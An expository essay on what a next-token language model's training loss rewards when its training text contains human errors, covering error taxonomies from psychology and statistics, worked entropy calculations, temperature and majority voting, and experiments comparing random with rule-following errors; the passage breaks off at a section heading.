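# Systematic and Random Human Errors as Targets for a Next-Token Predictor

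## Next-token prediction and the kinds of human error

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. Most large language models start out as next-token predictors. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and a next-token predictor estimates how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next in a given text. After "The capital of Kenya is", a good predictor puts nearly all the probability on "Nairobi". To generate text, the program's operators draw one token according to these probabilities, add it to the text and run the program on the result.

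Developers train a next-token predictor on a large body of human writing, adjusting its internal numbers so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability than before. This lowers the cross-entropy loss, which measures, in bits, how improbable the actual next token was on average under the model's predictions. The loss does not measure whether the text is true. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), an essay from the AI company Anthropic, gives the example of a worked solution to 347 × 28, which takes an understanding of long multiplication to continue accurately. That holds if the writer could multiply, but a pupil who drops every carry would write 2,426 for the first line of working, 347 × 8, instead of 2,776. On that pupil's text, the predictor gets a lower loss by giving 2,426 a higher probability than the correct answer.

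Human text contains many lines like that one. It is unclear how a predictor arrives at 2,426, or whether it must compute 2,776 in the process.

### Base models and assistants

A base model is a next-token predictor that has had no further training. Few people use one. Chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT have also gone through what Marks and colleagues call post-training, in which developers set up dialogues between a user and an "Assistant", then adjust the model to make helpful and accurate replies more likely and inaccurate or harmful ones less likely. If an assistant declines to repeat a popular misconception, post-training may be the only reason.

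*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) found that post-training has a more complicated effect than simply removing human error, a change anyone could correct for. The study paired 120 base models with post-trained models from the same developers and tested how well each predicted 10,050 decisions that people had made in games of bargaining, persuasion and negotiation and in repeated games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each model received the rules and the history of play up to the person's decision. The researchers took the probabilities it gave to the possible answers, such as "accept" or "reject", and correlated them with what people did. After they dropped the pairs that gave no usable predictions, the base model predicted better in 213 comparisons and the post-trained model in 22. Base models still won about five to one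 when both models got the same plain text, so the chat format does not explain the gap.

The result reverses for games that people played only once, where the post-trained model won 57 of 71 comparisons, and for choices between simple lotteries, where it won 62 of 90. The same reversal appears within the bargaining games, where post-trained models won 61 to 32 at the first round but lost 82 to 4 from the second round on. Shapira and colleagues explain this by saying that post-trained models are pulled towards choices that theory recommends or that human raters approve of. This helps when people behave that way, as they roughly do in one-shot games, but hurts once grudges and reputations build up.

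These are strategic choices, very different from spelling or arithmetic, so the ratios don't apply to other human errors. But the reversal shows that post-training can make a model match people less closely on one task and more closely on another, so an assistant's behaviour is only indirect evidence about what prediction alone produces.

### Shared errors, person-specific errors and random slips

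A shared error is one that many people make in the same form. For example, many adults believe that people use only ten per cent of their brains, and anyone who has seen this claim often enough can finish the sentence "We only use ten per cent of" without knowing anything about its writer.

A person-specific error also recurs, but only in one writer's work. For example, a cook who has the oven conversion wrong might write 200°C as 350°F in every recipe (it should be about 390°F). Someone who had read three of the cook's earlier recipes would expect this error, but a stranger would not.

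A typist who spells "from" correctly forty times and then types "form" has made a random slip. A reader who knows the typist's work may be able to predict the rate of such slips, about one per page, and their typical forms, with swapped letters more likely than a stray "q". But the reader cannot predict that a slip will occur at this particular word.

People call both the cook's error and the typist's "idiosyncratic" because neither is widely shared, but the two differ in how much a predictor gains from seeing more of the person's writing. The cook's next error becomes easier to predict with more text, provided the predictor can identify the writer. More of the typist's writing helps only until the predictor has a good estimate of the error rate.

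### Slips and mistakes in psychology

Psychologists mainly divide errors into slips and mistakes, rather than into systematic and random errors. In *Categorization of Action Slips*, Norman (1981) defined a slip as an action that the person did not intend, and examined about a thousand incidents to find out how slips arise. In one, someone typing a note to students about when to meet was thinking of lunch and wrote "can we eat". In another example, a driver means to stop at the fish store but follows the usual route home instead. Norman set aside errors in choosing a goal or solving a problem, which the literature calls mistakes.

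The British psychologist James Reason uses the same division in *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*. He writes that a physician who prescribes 5 milligrams instead of 0.5 has made a slip, while one who applies the wrong formula when adjusting a dose has made a mistake. The slip is a failure to carry out a good plan, whereas the mistake is in the plan itself, which the physician carries out correctly.

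Slips are random errors and mistakes systematic ones only about half the time. Reason lists the belief that errors are random among the myths of the subject, and his best counterexample is a children's game. One player asks another which tree acorns come from, what noise a frog makes, what a funny story is, what another word for a cape is and what rises from a bonfire. After answering oak, croak, joke, cloak and smoke, the other player is asked what the white of an egg is called. The vast majority of people say "yolk". This looks like a slip psychologically, because they know better, but it is very predictable, so for a predictor it is a shared error. A mistake can also be random, as when a tired doctor reasons badly through an unfamiliar case in a way that neither this doctor nor any other will ever repeat.

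The psychological distinction between errors depends on whether the person had the right answer or intention available, while the distinction relevant to a next-token predictor is whether the error recurs. Both matter here, but neither establishes whether a model that produces the error has the right answer available.

Norman also shows that a slip can have a lot of structure even when its timing can't be predicted. He once said "reputation" when he meant "representation". The two words begin and end alike and are the same part of speech, so the sentence was still grammatical. But when someone said "You need a pencil to turn that slot", meaning a coin, Norman admitted that his theory could not explain why the word was "pencil". The speaker's thoughts at that moment might have explained it, but they aren't in the text. "Random" here means only that the slip can't be predicted from the text,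 though it may well have had a cause.

Slips and mistakes probably also reach print at different rates. Norman found that people catch many of their slips as they make them. Mistakes can go unnoticed for long periods, according to Reason, as quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation. If so, edited text should contain fewer slips than its writers made, but most of their mistakes.

### Bias and noise

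The statistical division of error into bias and noise is closer to the predictor's. *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, an excerpt from Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein's book *Noise*, illustrates it with teams at a shooting range. One team's shots show bias because they all land close together but well off centre, perhaps because the gunsight is bent. Another team's shots show noise because they land all over the target. An onlooker can predict where the first team's next shot will go but has little idea about the second's. The human-factors researcher Alphonse Chapanis made a similar comparison decades earlier, in a passage that Human Kinetics' *Using constant error and variable error* reprints. He considered the rifleman whose shots cluster in the wrong place the better shot, since adjusting the sights will correct the error.

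For numerical judgments the split is exact. Take each person's error (the estimate minus the true value). Bias is the average of these errors and noise is their standard deviation, and, as Kahneman puts it in an interview with Nesterak, in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About 'Noise'*,

mean squared error = bias² + noise².

Suppose four people guess the weight of a 100-gram letter at 108, 112, 108 and 112 grams. The average guess is 110 grams, so the bias is 10. Each guess lies 2 grams from that average, so the noise squared is 4. The squared errors are 64, 144, 64 and 144, and their average is 104, which equals the bias squared (100) plus the noise squared (4).

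Bias maps fairly well onto shared error, which is the phrase Sibony and Sunstein use for it in their summary of the book *Noise*. The mapping fails for noise, because they use that term for every error that people do not share. They divide noise into three kinds. Level noise is the difference between a generally harsh judge and a generally lenient one. Pattern noise comes from judges being harsh or lenient about different things. Occasion noise is the same judge deciding the same case differently on another day.

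Two of the book's examples differ greatly in how predictable the errors are. Among judges who received asylum cases at random, one admitted 5% of applicants and another 88%. An applicant's outcome therefore depends heavily on the chance assignment of a judge, but a clerk who knows which judge has the file can often predict it with almost complete confidence. Software developers who estimated the same task on two separate days gave figures that differed by 71% on average, and knowing which developer made an estimate helps much less in predicting it. Kahneman and colleagues count both cases as noise, which is right for their purposes because they are concerned with organisations that want consistent judgments. For a predictor, the judges show person-specific regularities, while the developers' inconsistency is much closer to random slips.

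Three psychologists who study how individuals weigh evidence objected on just this point. Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth (2021), in *"Noise" and Social Judgment Theory*, write the split as

(pattern noise)² = (stable pattern noise)² + (occasion noise)²

and argue that the stable part is no noise at all. It is the person's policy, the consistent way in which he or she weighs the facts, and it may reflect an honest difference of opinion. They can also show that it predicts. In a 1976 study that they describe, Roose and Doherty fitted an equation to the hiring judgments of each of 16 insurance managers and checked it on cases held back from the fitting. The correlations between equation and manager ran from .45 to .70. Squaring them, a simple formula for one person accounted for between a fifth and a half of the variation in that person's judgments.

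The rest may not all be random. If a person's policy is more complicated than the equation allows, the part the equation misses also ends up in the remainder, and a better predictor could recover it. How much human error counts as random therefore depends partly on the predictor and the information available to it.

### The 2023 exchange

In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the dangers of advanced AI, argued in a short post that OpenAI's GPT models, which are next-token predictors, learn to predict human text, and that this can be much harder than producing it. For example, anyone with a calculator can multiply two large primes and write down the product followed by the two factors, but a predictor that reads the product first has to factor it to predict the numbers that follow.

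Yudkowsky applied the same reasoning to errors. He argued that a model is trained to predict people's errors, which does not require it to be error-prone in the way that people are. You simply make an error, whereas an outside mind has to know you well to predict which one you will make. If that mind became an actress and played you on stage, it would guess your errors and perform them without becoming as error-prone as you are. As an extreme case, Yudkowsky imagined a person who makes up nonsense words on request, and a mind, far beyond any GPT of the time, that assigns a 20% probability to the correct next nonsense word.

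Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, replied that prediction indeed has no ceiling at human level, but that parts of the argument for this conclusion were wrong. Kulveit noted that any real predictor has limited computation and suggested, simplifying somewhat, that human errors are either systematic or random. The simplest way to predict a systematic error is often to emulate the process that produced it. Predicting random errors would be like predicting lottery numbers, and a bounded system would waste capacity trying. Kulveit also objected more generally that what a loss function would reward in the limit tells you little about what a system will learn, just as the chance to profit from predicting the lottery hasn't enabled people to do so.

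Kulveit's two categories leave out person-specific errors, which the actress example depends on. An actress who has studied you plays these errors, which look random to a stranger but not to her. Yudkowsky is right that knowing the person helps, though Kulveit is right that it doesn't help with the random slips. The point about emulation also still holds, because an actress who has learned that the cook always writes 350°F can play the part without ever learning the correct conversion.

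Yudkowsky replied that his post was meant to refute one argument, that an AI trained to imitate human text cannot become smarter than the people who wrote it because imitation would never require abilities that humans lack. He was not claiming that predicting text perfectly is harder in principle than perfectly solving the problems humans evolved to solve. Kulveit agreed that the imitation argument was bad, but still thought task difficulty was a poor basis for comparing humans with models, and wanted to look at how each is built and what limits it.

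Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher formerly at OpenAI, accepted that GPT is best thought of as a predictor, but noted that the loss function doesn't determine whether the model does its most useful thinking in order to predict what a human would say or by predicting it. For example, one can ask the model directly for the outcome of a news story, or ask it to predict what a person would write while reasoning step by step towards the outcome. If the second method gives better answers, some of the model's ability comes from copying human reasoning steps, which work for the model for the same reasons they work for people. Christiano expected each method to do better in some respects. A perfect predictor would have little use for the copied steps, but Christiano thought AI would transform the world well before anyone built one, so the question has to be settled by experiment.

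The steps a model copies can also be wrong. Applied to errors, Christiano's question is whether a model that writes 2,426 computed the correct product and then adjusted it for the pupil's mistake, or followed the pupil's procedure without computing the correct product.

### What an ideal predictor needs and what a trained model does

Separating two questions resolves much of the disagreement. The first is which facts would improve the probabilities of an ideal predictor, one with unlimited computation and only the text to go on. Reasoning alone can often answer this. If a pupil drops every carry, the ideal predictor needs the digits and the habit, but not the correct sum, 2,776. If the pupil drops the carries in half the problems and gets the others right, it needs both the correct sum and the sum without carries, since either may come next.

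Analyzing an ideal predictor cannot show what a trained model does. The same 2023 discussion offers an analogy to rock-paper-scissors in which you see your opponent's move in advance, but strongly encrypted. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, but a player can win a third of the time without breaking it. It would be odd to credit that player with great powers because a perfect player would have them.

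A model's output alone doesn't show whether a false statement is a well-predicted human error or a gap in the model's own knowledge, because both can produce the same text. Marks and colleagues imagine a character in a story who states that water boils at 50°C. The author may have given the character the error on purpose or may have believed it too. Models also make errors that few people would make, such as stating that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. Telling the two kinds of error apart requires evidence from the model's answers when the text calls for the truth, or from its internal activations while it writes the falsehood.

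## What the training loss rewards when text contains errors

When a pupil drops every carry, a predictor lowers its loss on the pupil's work by predicting 2,426. The reduction from predicting the wrong answer, and the further reduction from having the correct one as well, depend on how often people write each. Both reductions are easy to calculate exactly for small invented populations.

### Entropy and divergence

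Suppose many people answer the same question, and a fraction p(x) of them write the answer x. A predictor gives that answer the probability q(x). When someone writes x, the surprise is log₂(1/q(x)) bits, which is 1 bit if q(x) was a half, 2 bits if it was a quarter and about 6.6 bits if it was one in a hundred. The cross-entropy loss is the average surprise over everybody's answers:

loss = Σ p(x) log₂(1/q(x))

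A little algebra splits this into two sums:

loss = Σ p(x) log₂(1/p(x)) + Σ p(x) log₂(p(x)/q(x))

The sum on the left is the entropy of people's answers. It doesn't contain q, so no predictor can change it. It is zero if everybody writes the same thing and grows as the answers spread out. The sum on the right is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the extra bits that result when q differs from p.

The divergence is never negative. For any positive number y, ln y is at most y − 1, so Σ p(x) ln(q(x)/p(x)) is at most Σ q(x) − Σ p(x), which is at most zero. The divergence is the first sum with its sign reversed and converted to bits, and it is zero only when q(x) equals p(x) for every answer. The loss is therefore lowest only when the model gives each answer exactly the probability with which people write it.

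Statisticians call this kind of loss a proper scoring rule. *All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So* (2025) states that the true conditional distribution minimises it, where "true" means the distribution the data follow, mistakes included. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) argues that this training gives a model reliable confidence in its answers, provided that the training data represent the task well. That condition fails when most of the people who wrote the data were wrong, and a model that matches the data perfectly will then be confident in their error.

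*Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues, 2020) used the same split to interpret training results at OpenAI. As models grow, their loss tends to follow a constant plus a term that shrinks towards zero. The constant estimates the entropy and the shrinking term estimates the divergence. This method gave plausible entropy estimates for images and video, but no meaningful estimate for natural language. Even a good estimate would be a poor measure of human error, since much of what nobody can predict in a text is the writer's choice among good words.

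*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence on how close trained models get to the optimum. The study sampled many answers to each question from base models, grouped them by meaning and checked whether the most common one was right. When about 70% of a base model's short answers agreed, the shared answer was right about 70% of the time. The proposed explanation is that if the shared answer were right only 60% of the time, simply lowering its probability would reduce the loss, and training should already have made such an easy improvement. Post-training by reinforcement learning broke this match, and so did asking for step-by-step reasoning.

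This evidence is encouraging but indirect. The tests compared the models' predictions with correct answers, so they show that base models assign about the right total probability to wrong answers, but not whether that probability goes to the wrong answers people give.

### Case A: random slips

Ask a large group of people for 7 × 8, and suppose that 90% write 56 while ten wrong answers get 1% each. To keep things simple, treat each answer as a single token. The best possible loss is the entropy:

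0.9 × log₂(1/0.9) + 10 × 0.01 × log₂(1/0.01) ≈ 0.14 + 0.66 = 0.80 bits

A predictor that guessed uniformly among the eleven possible answers would have a loss of log₂ 11, or about 3.46 bits. Without further information about the people, no predictor can achieve an average loss below 0.80 bits. Slips account for most of this minimum loss, even though they make up only a tenth of the answers.

Training also rewards a model for learning how often people slip. A predictor that gave 56 a probability of 99.9%, and each wrong answer 0.01%, would have an average loss of 1.33 bits, because its loss on each slip would exceed 13 bits. A predictor that gave slips zero probability would have an infinite loss as soon as one appeared.

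But none of this helps unless the predictor can identify the right answer, because the slips scatter around it. A predictor that put 90% on 54 and 1% on each of the other answers would have a loss of 6.58 bits, much higher than the loss from guessing.

In this example, a model could rank 56 first without being able to multiply, simply because it had seen "7 × 8 = 56" thousands of times. For a rarer product such as 347 × 28, it would have to multiply, so training on text with random slips rewards becoming good at arithmetic. Real slips would probably also produce some wrong answers more often than others, such as 63, the next entry in the seven times table. A predictor that learned which errors are more common could get a loss below 0.80 bits.

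### Case B: a shared error

Now suppose the question is 0.2 × 0.3. The right answer is 0.06, but 60% of a group of pupils write 0.6, perhaps because they multiply 2 by 3 and keep one decimal place. Another 30% get it right, and ten other answers get 1% each. The entropy is

0.6 × log₂(1/0.6) + 0.3 × log₂(1/0.3) + 10 × 0.01 × log₂(1/0.01) ≈ 1.63 bits

The table compares this minimum with the losses of predictors that know less.

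| Predictor | Loss (bits) |
|---|---|
| Matches the pupils' answers exactly | 1.63 |
| 60% on the shared error, the rest spread evenly over the other eleven answers | 2.35 |
| 89% on the shared error, 1% on each other answer | 2.76 |
| Uniform guess over all twelve answers | 3.58 |
| 89% on the right answer, 1% on each other answer | 4.70 |

The predictor that is nearly sure of the correct answer does worst, more than a bit worse than guessing. Perfect arithmetic hurts a predictor here if it has learned nothing about pupils.

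A predictor that has learned only the error does much better, but its loss is still 1.13 bits above the minimum. About 0.4 of those bits come from overconfidence, since it gives 89% to an answer that only 60% of pupils write. The predictor in the second row of the table gives the error the correct 60% but has no information about which of the other eleven answers is correct, and its loss is still about 0.7 bits above the minimum. So 0.7 bits is the better measure of how much information about the right answer reduces the loss in this case.

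The minimum loss, which is the entropy of the pupils' answers, falls in this example as fewer pupils get the sum right. Suppose 89% wrote the wrong answer, 0.6, and only 1% wrote the correct one, 0.06, with every other answer at least as common as 0.06. A predictor that matched these percentages would reach the minimum loss without knowing which of the remaining answers was correct. If everybody wrote 0.6, the entropy would be zero, and knowing the right answer would not help the predictor reduce its loss.

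This holds for each question taken alone. Over many questions, the correct answer can still be a useful intermediate step in predicting the wrong one. If pupils multiply −4 by 17 correctly but then drop the minus sign and write 68, a predictor needs the product to predict their answer, even if none of them ever writes −68.

### Random for whom?

Whether entropy is irreducible depends on what information the predictor has. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) gives the minimum loss as H(Y|X), the entropy that remains in the output Y once the input X is known. This entropy comes from relevant information that the input leaves out. Some of that information is resolvable, meaning that somebody could supply it, for instance by adding a document to the prompt. The rest is unresolvable because it depends on matters like taste that have no fixed value.

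Majumdar counts arithmetic among the tasks with no such gap because the question determines the answer. This holds only if the target is the correct answer, since the answers people write for 7 × 8 have 0.80 bits of entropy.

Case B shows how much context can lower the loss. Suppose that pupils who write 0.6 always misplace the decimal point in this way, that those who write 0.06 never do, and that earlier answers identify each pupil's group. The best average loss then falls from 1.63 bits to 0.33, all of it from the scatter among the ten odd answers. The other 1.3 bits or so seemed irreducible only because the predictor did not have the pupil's other work. A model can use this kind of evidence to learn one writer's errors from context.

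We can't tell from the percentages alone whether earlier answers would help predict the next one. The percentages in case A would be the same whether everybody slips one time in ten or one person in ten always gets 7 × 8 wrong, but earlier answers help only in the second situation.

How well a predictor can do depends on its computing power as well as its information. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) use the example of a pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short secret seed into a long string of digits. The program and the seed determine every digit, but if the generator is good, no predictor with realistic computing time can do noticeably better than chance without the seed. They call the unpredictability that remains under a given limit on computing time time-bounded entropy. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*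 (2020) makes the converse point that computation can create usable information, as when someone decrypts an intercepted message.

A human error can be random in the same sense. A muddled chain of reasoning may completely determine the wrong answer and still be far too hard to reconstruct.

Finzi and colleagues also give a reason to doubt that a predictor with limited computation must retrace the process it predicts. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that switch on and off by a simple rule. An observer with unlimited computation can run the rule, but a limited one does better to learn the shapes that emerge and how they move, even though they aren't part of the rule. Similarly, a model might predict people's errors from regularities that are easy to compute but play no part in how people make them. The loss doesn't require emulation, though Kulveit may well be right that it is often the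 simplest method.

### Which errors are worth the capacity

A model also has limited capacity. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, compare training to packing a knapsack, where the best strategy is to choose the items with the most value for the space they fill. For a language model, the value of a piece of knowledge is how much it lowers the average loss, which is roughly how often the knowledge applies multiplied by the bits it saves each time.

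Some theories of how models improve with size depend on this idea. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, propose that models learn knowledge and skills in discrete chunks, starting with those the training text uses most often. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) describes the gain from one chunk as a drop in loss from b to a on the tokens that require it, so the total gain is the number of those tokens times (b − a).

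In case B, a predictor that assigned nearly all its probability to the right answer would save about 3 bits per answer by learning how pupils respond. If such answers occurred a million times in the training text, that would save 3 million bits. Learning about the cook who writes 350°F for 200°C might save 6 bits each time, but only 240 bits over forty recipes. The predictor would therefore make much better use of its capacity by learning that writers in general repeat their own conversions than by memorising this one cook.

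Gu and colleagues tested the knapsack idea by mixing biographies of invented people into ordinary web text and training models on the result. Their models with 70 million parameters learned almost nothing about these people when the biographies made up a quarter of the text or less. Accuracy began to climb steadily only above about 30%. At 20%, accuracy was still close to zero after they extended the training until each biography had appeared about 3,000 times. Larger models could learn the biographies when they made up a smaller share of the text.

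Those models are tiny by current standards, and the biographies contained facts, not errors. But the loss rewards predicting a commonly written falsehood exactly as it rewards predicting a commonly written fact. If the result carries over, a small model may completely miss an uncommon human error that a larger one reproduces. Training experiments with planted errors can test this.

### Temperature and majority voting

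How often a model repeats an error also depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly sampling favours likely tokens. At temperature 1, sampling leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, so an ideal predictor of case A writes 56 nine times out of ten and reproduces a human slip the rest of the time.

*Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) gives the standard rule for other temperatures, which raises each next-token probability to the power 1/temperature and then rescales the results to sum to one. A temperature of 0.5 therefore squares the probabilities before rescaling. In case A, the right answer gets 0.81 and the ten slips get 0.0001 each, so the right answer rises from 90% to 0.81/0.811, about 99.9%. In case B, the shared error gets 0.36, the right answer 0.09 and the other ten 0.001 in total, so the error rises from 60% to about 80% and the right answer falls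 from 30% to about 20%.

A low temperature therefore favours the most common answer, whether or not it is correct. Raising the temperature does not fix case B, because it moves probability to the ten rare answers as well as to the correct one. No temperature raises the probability of the correct answer noticeably above 30%.

As the temperature approaches zero, the model always gives its single most likely answer. This is equivalent to a vote in which everyone whose answer was in the training data has one vote. People usually defend majority voting on the grounds that a crowd can be wiser than its members, because their errors differ and split the vote. This happens in case A, where 56 gets ninety times as many votes as each other answer. In case B the errors are concentrated on one answer, so the model gives that wrong answer.

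When answers are longer than one token, lowering the temperature and voting can give different results. Karan and Du show that lowering the temperature token by token is not the same as sharpening the probabilities of whole answers. Suppose the right answer has 60% probability, split equally among three wordings, while the wrong answer has 40% and a single wording, and the first token shows which answer will follow. At temperature 0.5, token-by-token sampling gives the right answer 69% of the time. Squaring the probabilities of the complete texts gives it only 43% of the time, because each of its wordings is less common than the wrong answer's single wording. A vote that groups answers by meaning would pick the right answer.

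Voting can also be applied to a model's output, by sampling many answers to one question and keeping the most common, a technique called self-consistency. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) drew 64 answers per question from each of two small models on 198 graduate-level science questions. Compared with taking a single answer, voting lowered the chance of being right on 56.6% of the questions for one model and 65.7% for the other. Overall accuracy still rose slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% for the first model and from 27.3% to 31.3% for the second, because a minority of questions gained a lot. The losses follow the pattern of case B. If a model's answers are split as the pupils' are, one sample is right 30% of the time, and a vote among 64 is right less than 1% of the time.

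In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) measured this with a collision index, the probability that two wrong answers drawn at random are the same. It is 0.10 in case A and about 0.74 in case B. Althoubi compared the same models with step-by-step reasoning on and off, and the index was higher with reasoning in all ten comparisons. In one, on multiple-choice questions with ten options, it rose from 0.59 to 0.77. Reasoning also made the models wrong less often, and the two effects on voting roughly cancelled out.

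Asking several different models may not help much either. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4%. These errors were made by assistants, and nobody has shown that the assistants copied them from people. Still, errors in practice can be concentrated enough for a wrong answer to win a vote.

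### When a model outperforms the people it learned from

*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) works out when a model trained only to imitate a group of experts can outperform the best of them. In the paper's setting, the experts answer the same kinds of question, and each training example comes from an expert picked at random. The predictor with the lowest loss is then the average of the experts. At temperature 1, its expected score is the average of theirs, so it can't beat the best expert.

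At low temperatures, the model can sometimes beat the best expert. Zhang and colleagues proved that it does so at every sufficiently low temperature if and only if always giving the most likely answer also does. (Their temperature formula differs from the standard one, but both converge on the most likely answer as the temperature approaches zero.) They describe two such situations. One is a single expert who is always right except for occasional random answers. The other is a group in which each expert is reliable on some questions and answers the rest at random.

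Case A meets the condition if everybody gets 7 × 8 wrong one time in ten, because the low-temperature model always gets it right. If instead nine people in ten always get it right, the model can only match them. Case B fails the condition either way, because the low-temperature model always writes 0.6 and so does worse on this sum than any pupil who ever gets it right.

Zhang and colleagues tested the theory on chess. Models trained on games by players rated up to 1000 or up to 1300 reached ratings of about 1500 when sampled at a temperature of 0.001. A model trained on games by players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players, which the researchers attributed to less variety in the players' moves.

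The theory assumes that every expert is equally likely to write about every question, which is not true of the internet. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, drop this assumption and separate three ways a model can surpass its sources. In skill denoising, sampling at a low temperature removes scattered errors. In skill selection, the model learns mostly from experts writing about what they know. In skill generalization, it combines facts that no single expert knows all of.

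In the denoising experiment, simulated experts each received a large set of facts about fictional people and places, with some facts replaced by random errors. A small model then trained on what the experts wrote. With 100 experts who each knew just 20% of the facts, the model completed more than 80% of the facts correctly at temperature 0. On a typical fact, about twenty experts give the correct answer and the other eighty give varied wrong ones. At temperature 1, the model's accuracy stayed close to that of its experts.

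Abreu and colleagues point out that people who are not experts often share their misconceptions, so denoising cannot always work. Selection could help in such cases. For two experts a and b, they show that it requires

E[(rₐ − r_b)(gₐ − g_b)] > 0

where r is how well an expert does on a question, g is the probability that the expert is the one writing about it, and E is the average over questions. In other words, each expert must tend to write more than the other where he or she knows more.

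Case B could reverse if people who know that 0.2 × 0.3 is 0.06 write about such problems three times as often as everyone else. The right answer would then make up about 56% of the answers in the text, though not in the population, and the shared error 37.5%. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 would now raise the right answer's probability to 69%. The loss depends on how often an answer is written, not on how many people believe it, so a misconception that most people hold but few write down may do little harm.

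In the experiments on selection, models reached nearly perfect accuracy when there were enough experts and they kept to their own subjects, even if each knew only 1% of the facts. This is good evidence that a model can pool specialists' knowledge. It is weaker evidence that a model can overcome an error the other writers share, because the experts' errors again seem to have been random replacements.

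## What models learn from random and from consistent errors

In *Compression Favors Consistency, Not Truth*, Krestnikov (2026) directly tested how models handle errors that agree with one another by training models from scratch on two purpose-built bodies of text. The texts contained the same kinds of problem and the same number of wrong solutions, and differed only in whether the wrong solutions followed a rule.

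### Equal numbers of right and wrong solutions

The main models are small transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models. They resemble GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, and have between 3.5 million and 86 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. They process text one character at a time. The text consists of short worked solutions to problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation. In the main corpus, each of 5,000 problems appears once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one, and nothing in the problem indicates which will follow.

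In one version of this corpus, the wrong solutions contain random errors. The program that writes them changes a step in some plausible way, for example by simplifying 6x + 15 − 4x to 2x + 11 instead of 2x + 15. In the other version, the wrong solutions apply a wrong rule consistently. For example, whenever a problem requires multiplying out a bracket, the wrong solution multiplies only the first term and turns a(b + c) into ab + c.

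In both versions, half the solutions are right, so an ideal predictor with no other information would give the right solution a probability of 50%. It would spread the other 50% over many wrong solutions in the random version, much as in case A, and put it all on one wrong solution in the rule version, as in case B. If a trained model gives the right solution more than 50%, minimizing the loss does not explain the excess, which must come from how the model learns.

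### Why one wrong solution is a poor comparison

In the first version of the paper, from March 2026, Krestnikov scored the models by pairing each right solution with one wrong solution and counting how often the model assigned the right one a higher probability. Models trained on random errors chose the right solution in 83.1% of pairs, while models trained on errors that followed a consistent rule chose it about half the time. The models seemed to have a strong preference for truth that disappeared when the errors were consistent.

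But a model with no such preference would produce the same pattern. Suppose half the training solutions to a problem are right and the other half are split evenly among five different wrong ones. A model that copies these frequencies exactly will give the right solution a probability of 50% and each wrong one 10%. The right solution is then five times as likely as any wrong one it is paired with, although the model has only matched the data. If the errors all follow one rule, the same copying gives 50% to the right solution and 50% to the single wrong one, so the model favors neither.

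Krestnikov therefore replaced the comparison. The new measure lists every wrong solution that the error-writing program could have produced for a problem, adds up the probabilities the model gives them, and computes

share = P(right) / (P(right) + sum of P(wrong) over all possible wrong solutions)

Because each problem appears once right and once wrong, a model that only matches frequencies scores exactly 50%, however many wrong solutions there are.

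The measure works badly for very small models. Krestnikov also trained models on text that contained no wrong solutions, where the share should be 100%. On one set of problems, the model with 86 million parameters scored 99.7%, but the one with 3.5 million scored 64.1%. A score below 50% may therefore mean that a model is bad at mathematics, though this is a less likely explanation for a score above 50%.

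### The right solution's share

At 86 million parameters, the right solution's share of the probability was 59.0% against random errors and 48.8% against the consistent rule. In the same random-error models, the right solution had 77.6% of the probability when compared with a single wrong one, but most of this apparent advantage came from the probability of errors being split among many wrong solutions.

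Krestnikov repeated the test on a second corpus, where each problem appears with either a right or a wrong solution but not both. The table gives the right solution's share at each model size.

| Parameters | Random errors, main corpus | Random errors, second corpus | One rule, second corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 50.2% | 47.3% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 57.6% | 49.2% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 59.0% | 50.0% |
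| 86 million | 59.0% | 59.4% | 50.1% |

Results from the two corpora agree only at the largest model size. Below that size, models trained on the second corpus prefer right solutions from 12 million parameters up, while those trained on the main corpus show no preference. Larger models of a newer design, with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, favored the right solution 54.5% to 56.8% of the time against random errors and 49.3% to 50.7% of the time against rule-based errors. Small models fall slightly below 50% on rule-based errors, probably because the rule's wrong solutions are a little shorter than the right ones.

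These models therefore prefer truth to random error, but only modestly. A model that assigns a probability of 59% to the right solution when the text has it 50% of the time has a loss only about 0.02 bits per solution above the minimum, so training pushes it only weakly toward 50%.

The right solution's share can rise without any preference for truth, because the share counts only the wrong solutions on the list. A model that assigns high probability to an error, but spreads it over many possible forms, may put some of it on wrong solutions that the program could never write. This would lower the total for the listed wrong solutions and raise the right solution's share. Krestnikov acknowledges that the share is not the model's total probability of being right, and that good scores from models trained on clean text do not rule out a bias in models trained on contradictions.

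### What the models write

Krestnikov also had the models solve problems by greedy decoding (temperature zero). At 86 million parameters, models trained on random errors solved 52.8% of the problems, and models trained on a consistent rule solved 35.5%. The gap was widest in factoring, at 70.4% against 38.3%. Neither group completed any multi-step arithmetic problem correctly.

This 17-point difference is larger than the difference in shares because greedy decoding, like a majority vote, favours the right solution when probability is split among different wrong solutions. The 3.5-million-parameter models already differed by 10 points, although the share shows no preference for truth at that size. More truthful output alone therefore doesn't show that training moved any probability towards the truth.

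### How common the errors are

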